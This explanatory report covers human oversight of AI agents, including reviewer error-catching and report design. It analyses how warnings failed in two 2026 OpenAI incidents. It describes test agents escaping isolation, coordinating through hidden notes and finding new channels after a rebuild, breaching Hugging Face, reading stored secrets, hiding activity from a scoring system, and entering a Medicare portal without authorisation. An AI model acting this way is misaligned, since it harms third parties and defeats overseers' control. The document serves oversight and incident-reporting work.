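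In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. If oversight depends this much on skill, losing that skill would seriously weaken oversight. But people with more experience of agents were no worse at finding defects, which suggests that regular use had not already damaged their judgement. The study had only 36 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

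Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often while the work is still under way. Some evidence suggests that people can improve. In the hidden-defect study, the share of defects participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw how their first three solutions had done. Every participant received this feedback, so practice may explain part of the rise. In ordinary work, people may never learn which errors they missed.

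Mitchell and colleagues agree that clearer explanations and better logs are necessary, but say that people seldom study explanations closely and may trust an agent more simply because it provides one. The third Magentic-UI study fits that concern. Passi and Singh make a related argument in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. According to the Social Science Research Council, they found that to oversee a system, people need to know what it can do, see enough of its actions, control its behaviour and intervene in time. Of these, a better display mainly helps people see the system's actions.

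### Rotation and planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations rotate reviewers between tasks, or between doing a task with an agent and doing it alone. The second option also keeps reviewers' skills in use. They also recommend breaks and shared shifts for long or high-stakes work. These ideas come mostly from research on attention and from fields such as aviation, which limits pilots' hours, and none of the studies above tested them on people who supervise agents. A reviewer who has just rotated in knows less about what the agent has been doing, and rotation can't help much with errors that people miss even when rested.

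An organisation can check whether reviewers are catching errors by planting a known mistake in an agent's work and recording whether the reviewer finds it. Airport security does this with software that adds images of prohibited items to X-rays of real bags. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or more training.

A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of how often one person catches mistakes. If a reviewer catches 6 out of 10, their true rate could plausibly be between about 31% and 83%. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%. A team would usually do better to pool the results and compare report layouts than to rank its members. The planted errors should also resemble real ones, such as an estimated price or a skipped file, because a misspelt heading would test only proofreading.

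Telling reviewers promptly what they missed may also keep them alert, though perhaps not for long. In the hidden-defect study, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, too few to measure how quickly attention fades, but the result hints that reminders need to be frequent.

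Planted errors carry their own risks. Someone has to remove them all before the work is used. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers might then concentrate on finding the planted errors.

### What this means for wording and layout

The order of a report should follow what could change the reader's decision, not the order in which the agent worked. In the aquarium task, a step list buries the estimated price between two routine searches. A short report could read as follows, with invented figures:

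> Annual passes would save you about $110 over four visits if you live outside Washington state. Residents pay less for daily tickets, so the passes might not be worth buying. Do you live in Washington?
>
> I could not find the price for a five-year-old, so I assumed $25 a visit. Even if that ticket were free, the passes would save you $10.

The order saves the reader from working out which assumption matters. The question about residence comes first because the answer could reverse the decision. The guessed price comes second because even if all four tickets were free, the saving would fall by only $100, too little to reverse it.

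A report should sound only as confident as its evidence allows. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A green check mark can have the same effect, so designers should reserve it for results that something other than the agent has verified. "The agent says it used the official price" and "A program matched this price to the official site" should have different marks. It also helps to label "not found" and "contradicted" separately, because a claim that was not found needs more searching, while a contradicted claim needs correcting.

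A shorter report helps only if it keeps the exceptions. A flowchart is short, but it leaves out the kind of detail that made the aquarium answers wrong. An empty list of assumptions is ambiguous, since the agent may have made no assumptions or failed to recognise the ones it made. Two participants in the third study suspected that something was missing when they saw few or no assumptions.

Readers' preferences don't reliably show how long a report should be. In the second study, people liked the original Magentic-UI display least but ranked it best for checking answers, even though its users had missed many errors in the first study. A team choosing between layouts should give people some reports with known errors and count how many errors they catch with each layout.

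For important decisions, a report can include a question that the reader must answer before approving. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking what assumption the approval rests on, or having people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. "Have you reviewed this?" is less useful because readers can click yes without checking. For the billing code, the question could be: "A customer is charged $50 and then refunded $50. What should the balance be?" The reader enters zero, and the software then runs the code and shows $50. After entering zero, the reader is less likely to overlook the conflict, which five participants missed when they saw similar evidence.

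Somebody still has to choose a question that exposes the error. If the agent writes the question, it may cover only the cases the agent already handled, so the original requirements or a list of past failures are better sources. Such questions also take effort, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI.

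## How warnings travel inside a company and to those affected

The person who notices that an agent has gone wrong often can't stop it, and the people it has harmed may not know anything has happened. Warnings therefore have to pass between teams, and sometimes between organisations. Two cases from 2026, both involving models OpenAI was testing, left unusually detailed records of where warnings stopped. In one, staff saw signs of trouble weeks before agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the other, OpenAI knew that an agent had entered an Australian government portal but took four weeks to tell the agency that ran it.

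### OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and the summary it published in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Who learned what | What they did |
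|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging notes with others, and agents using the internet without permission | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to agents in a security test | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After a shared internal service failed, responders found signs of unauthorised administrator control | Took the service offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
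| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security breach | On 17 July OpenAI wrote as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the breach | Told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI therefore had about six weeks after the first sighting, and two weeks after the June alert, when stopping the tests could have protected Hugging Face. The alert that finally led to action came six days after the breach ended. It helped OpenAI limit the damage to its own systems, but Hugging Face had already discovered the intrusion itself. OpenAI did not learn of its agents' part in the breach until a week after it happened,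 as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

The June alert failed at the decision stage of the time budget. The tool detected real activity, and the message reached people on duty, who investigated and correctly identified the source. Because detection, delivery and notice all worked, a faster or louder alert would have made no difference.

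OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on how much blame the company's handling of early warnings deserves. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the summary, it writes "should have" and acknowledges that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* is blunter and describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

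### Where the knowledge stopped

By 5 July, two groups at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging notes: the team in late May and the on-call staff on 27 June. But the leaders handling the July response did not know that the agents had set up a way to communicate, or why it mattered. They dealt with a security fault in one service by blocking the route they knew about, withdrawing the exposed passwords and restarting the tests. The rebuild also wiped the agents' notes, though nobody had planned that, and by 8 July the agents had found another way to leave notes.

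Someone who knew about all three events would have had to consider more than how to repair a compromised service, because agents that keep finding ways to cooperate against their instructions will probably do so again after the repairs.

An invented calculation shows how much a warning can lose when teams hold parts of it separately. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a test has a serious problem, and that each of three signals is five times as likely to appear if it does. The odds after seeing several signals are

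$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times 5^{n}$$

where *n* is the number of signals.

| Signals known | Odds of a serious problem | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| Two | 25 to 99 | 20% |
| Three | 125 to 99 | 56% |

Three teams with one signal each would all put the chance of a serious problem at 5%, and each might reasonably let the test continue. One person with all three signals would put it at 56%. This calculation assumes that the signals are independent. If they come from the same behaviour, the true figure would be lower than 56%, but still higher than any one team's estimate.

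The on-call staff in June also seem to have lacked a clear rule on severity. OpenAI is now developing a list of behaviours that require escalation whatever the responder thinks of them. It includes attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and breaching another organisation's security. Agents had already done at least the first two by 27 June. OpenAI may have had some rules before, but its promise of "clearer rules for when to escalate concerns" suggests they did not settle a case like this one. A fixed list is especially useful in a test of hacking skill, because staff expect such a test to set off alarms and can easily dismiss a real one as part of the test.

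It also seems that no one had the job of putting the signals together. OpenAI says that misbehaviour by agents doesn't always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. Researchers may see an odd result, security staff may see suspicious network traffic, and engineers may see a broken service. Paging systems group repeated alerts, but that would not have helped much here because the grouping works on faults that look alike.

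OpenAI's planned protocol will name the teams that must take part in a response and specify who can pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The power to approve a restart deserves as much attention as the power to stop. When the tests resumed on 7 July, OpenAI had fixed the fault that responders knew about. A simple safeguard would be to require whoever approves a restart to search for earlier alerts about the same test and ask the staff who handled them. That search would have turned up the ten-day-old June alert.

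### Pausing when nobody can rule out a problem

OpenAI has since connected a staff alert system to monitors that read its models' written reasoning and actions. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

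If both steps took the full time, the decision to pause would come about an hour after the monitor flagged the problem. On 19 July, responders took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests. At 14:43, while they were still investigating, agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. A one-hour limit would have run out 100 minutes earlier, at 13:03. But responders didn't connect the alert to the security tests until later, so at 13:03 they might not have known what to pause. OpenAI is building tools to find and halt tests by type, which should help with that.

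The rule also changes what happens when staff are unsure. Before, a test continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it, but under the rule, a test with a severe alert stops unless someone can show that the alert is false. The staff on duty on 27 June had confirmed that the activity was real, so if the alert had counted as severe, they would have had to pause the test two weeks before the breach.

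The weak point is that responders who are used to false alarms may be tempted to dismiss a real alert as a "false positive", since pausing a large test is expensive. OpenAI could check for this by having a second person review a sample of the dismissed alerts. It plans to end tests automatically if the people paged don't respond, so that a test no longer continues because an engineer is asleep.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved its monitors using what it had learned from this incident, and an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour would be harder to catch. Even an early page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test, and the June warning failed at that step.

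### The Medicare statistics portal

The Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to review its earlier tests, and the review uncovered the Australian case. Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health insurance system, had a public portal with statistics on health spending. In June, an experimental OpenAI model was looking for per-person spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it gained access to non-public parts of the portal. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI said it had not authorised this and had found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records.

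Most of the dates come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives them in Australian eastern time. Because of the time difference, American accounts put the access on 18 June and the public disclosure on 23 September.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date |
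| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 14:12 | Services Australia's security staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a weakness |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the incident |
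| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |

Two delays are easy to confuse here. One runs from the event and the other from OpenAI's discovery of it.

| | Until OpenAI's notice | Until public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Since the agent's access | 83 days | 97 days |
| Since OpenAI's discovery | 29 days | 43 days |

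OpenAI disclosed the breach 83 days after it happened, but for up to 54 of those days the company had not found it and so could not have been waiting to disclose it. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), which carries an Associated Press story, nevertheless states in its summary line that OpenAI "waited nearly three months to disclose the breach". *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) counts from the discovery and states that OpenAI waited a month.

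The two parts of the delay have different remedies. Better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days, but a legal duty to report promptly could not, since nobody can report what they haven't noticed. The 29 days were a choice, and a deadline could have shortened them. The same confusion affects the Hugging Face case. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, write that OpenAI waited until five days after Hugging Face's announcement to confirm its involvement. OpenAI had found the evidence only the day before it confirmed this.

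Some of the delay was on the Australian side. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, then took more than a week to get from the agency's security staff to the Prime Minister's office. Part of the reason was that it went to an inbox for tips. Staff checked the inbox about once a day and had to work out whether each tip was genuine, so a notice from a large AI company went through the same process as one from a member of the public. A sender can avoid this by telephoning a named official, asking for an acknowledgement, and contacting someone more senior if none comes.

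### OpenAI's explanation and the government's response

OpenAI apologised on 29 September. Smalley and Greig report that the company said it had delayed telling the government from mid-August because it needed time to investigate and wanted to give a full account. It accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner and kept the agencies up to date.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that staff chose the inbox because they had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. He agreed that going directly to government officials would have been better, and said that communication inside OpenAI "could have been much better". His explanation is plausible. Something similar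 happened in July, when one group treated an incident as a technical fault and the people who might have seen its wider importance did not hear enough about it.

Kwon also told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates. He described the lesson as "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

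Albanese called the direct implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that the information was not particularly sensitive and had since become public. Ministers objected mainly to the unauthorised access and to how they had learned of it. Albanese credited OpenAI with being constructive and open once the breach was public, according to *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (Xinhua, 2026).

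Although the direct harm was small, the delay left more time for someone else to find and use the same weakness. The agent had finished with the portal in June, but the weakness was still there when Services Australia confirmed it in September. A notice at any point in between could have reduced this risk, and one on 12 August would have let the agency close the portal about four weeks earlier.

### What the law required

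No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents, according to Fischer and Presta. They compare three state laws and the EU's AI Act. Under all four, the time limit for reporting begins when the company discovers an incident.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Who must be told | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
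| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially the same | The state, which has set up an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Essentially the same | State authorities | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" with one of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice sets 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm |

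California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or injury, one through loss of control over a model and the other through theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Medicare case meets none of these three. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided that the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

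The Hugging Face case comes closest to the fourth kind. Forlini reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that agents had concealed some of their activity from the automated scoring system. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. It is less clear that deceiving that system counts as deceiving the developer, or that the agents' behaviour showed a large enough increase in catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta conclude that no incident of this type has clearly met the definition.

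Neither the New York law nor the Illinois law was in force in the summer of 2026. Their shorter deadline would probably not have applied to either case anyway, because they use essentially the same definition. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that the New York law selects models by the computing power and money spent on training them. They would also consider how independently an agent works, what tools it has and where it operates.

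**The European Union.** OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is uncertain whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report at all. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, and the breach arguably involved none of them. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding. The Act's duties also begin only once a company places a model on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains, and the model mainly responsible was for internal research only. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, played a smaller part. The Act is even less likely to apply to the Medicare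 case, which involved an internal model and an Australian agency.

If the deadlines had applied to the Medicare case, they would have required a report at least two weeks before OpenAI sent its email on 10 September. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August, a five-day limit on 17 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August. But these laws require reports to regulators, so a company could meet every deadline without telling the organisation whose systems its agent had entered. California's emergency office could have received a prompt report while the portal in Australia stayed open. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that reports under the European code do not go to the public either.

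A deadline that starts at discovery also needs a definition of discovery. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found evidence of its agents' involvement, so its notice was prompt if discovery means that date. If discovery means 27 June, when its staff confirmed that agents were misusing an internal service, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the breach. But on 27 June there was no breach of Hugging Face to report. To have helped, a reporting duty would need to cover dangerous behaviour before it causes harm. It would also need to treat what any employee knows as known to the company, because otherwise a company would get more time to report if its teams didn't share information.

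Misbehaviour without a security breach falls outside most of these duties. In another case, OpenAI's agents filled a dormant wiki with posts. The company treated this as misalignment, meaning the models had acted against its intentions, and did not use the security process that led it to disclose the Hugging Face breach within a day. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI acknowledges that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misalignment. The wiki case also does not fit cleanly into the European categories, according to The Next Web.

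Australia may go further. A government review recommended that it consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review also suggested ways to encourage reports of near misses, such as legal protection for companies that come forward. The government accepted the recommendations and plans legislation in 2027.

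The review also recommends exploring a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. This could discourage early reporting, because a company might give prosecutors evidence before it knows how serious the incident is. Matias and Zhang argue that the New York law already gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. Protection for early reports would reduce that incentive, but if it is too broad, a company could escape responsibility for serious negligence by reporting it first. One way to address both problems is to protect the contents of the report but not the conduct it describes.

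### Early notice or complete notice

OpenAI had a respectable reason for waiting, because an early notice may be wrong and checking it takes the recipient's time. OpenAI's review of its past tests covered billions of runs and flagged activity at four Australian organisations. In one case, the agents seemed to have downloaded only public material. In another, it was unclear whether the information should have been accessible.

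The two cases nevertheless give reasons to send a partial notice early. One is that the recipient may have evidence the sender lacks. On 20 July, OpenAI found passwords for Hugging Face among its agents' files but could not tell what the agents had done with them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same passwords after its own investigation, and had found traces of OpenAI's systems. Neither company could have made the connection so quickly alone. In Australia, officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, 12 days after its email.

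The recipient can also often act before anyone has a full account. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its agent has exposed a serious weakness in an agency's portal. If the weakness exists, there is a 0.1% chance each day that someone else will exploit it and cause $5 million in damage. Waiting 29 days has an expected cost of about $70,000. If the agency can close the portal for a day to check, at a cost of $2,000, the early notice is well worth sending, even though it will be a false alarm half the time. Waiting would be better if the precaution were very expensive, such as closing a hospital's computer system on a weak suspicion.

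The third reason is that waiting does not guarantee accuracy. In its September email, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys). Its statement of 29 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned this after sending the email, or it may have used "credentials" in two senses. Either way, after four weeks of investigation, it gave an account that did not stay correct for another three weeks. Readers are more likely to treat "no evidence" as a settled finding and act on it when it follows a long investigation than when it appears in a notice marked as preliminary.

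Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry that the company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner" if it had found unauthorised access to Australian government sites. It had found none, so the promise was untested. Voluntary disclosure to the public can also be slow. Fischer and Presta report that Google took nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

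A company can avoid choosing between early and complete notice by sending several. The first should tell the recipient what to protect and when the next message will come. For the Medicare portal, a first notice in August might have read as follows, with invented details:

> **Subject: Our AI agent entered your Medicare statistics portal. Please confirm receipt today**
>
> On 19 June, an AI agent we were testing got into non-public parts of your statistics portal. We found this on 12 August. The weakness it used may still be open. We have seen no sign that it reached patient records, but we have not finished checking. We do not yet know which files it copied. Please restrict access to the portal and keep all logs since 1 June. Our security team can brief yours by phone today. We will write again by 14 August, even if we have nothing new.

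The request to keep logs must be sent before the full investigation is finished, because many systems delete old logs automatically. The promised date also keeps the recipient from taking silence as good news.

The company can notify the public on a different timetable. Announcing a weakness before the agency has closed it would show attackers where to look, and the tabled documents show that government staff worried about OpenAI going public before they were ready. But without an agreed publication date, a private notice can stay private indefinitely. The company and the agency could agree to publish as soon as the weakness is closed, or after a fixed number of days if repairs aren't finished by then. In each later notice, the company should state plainly which earlier statements have changed, since someone at the agency may have decided not to replace a password because the company first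 said that no credentials were involved.
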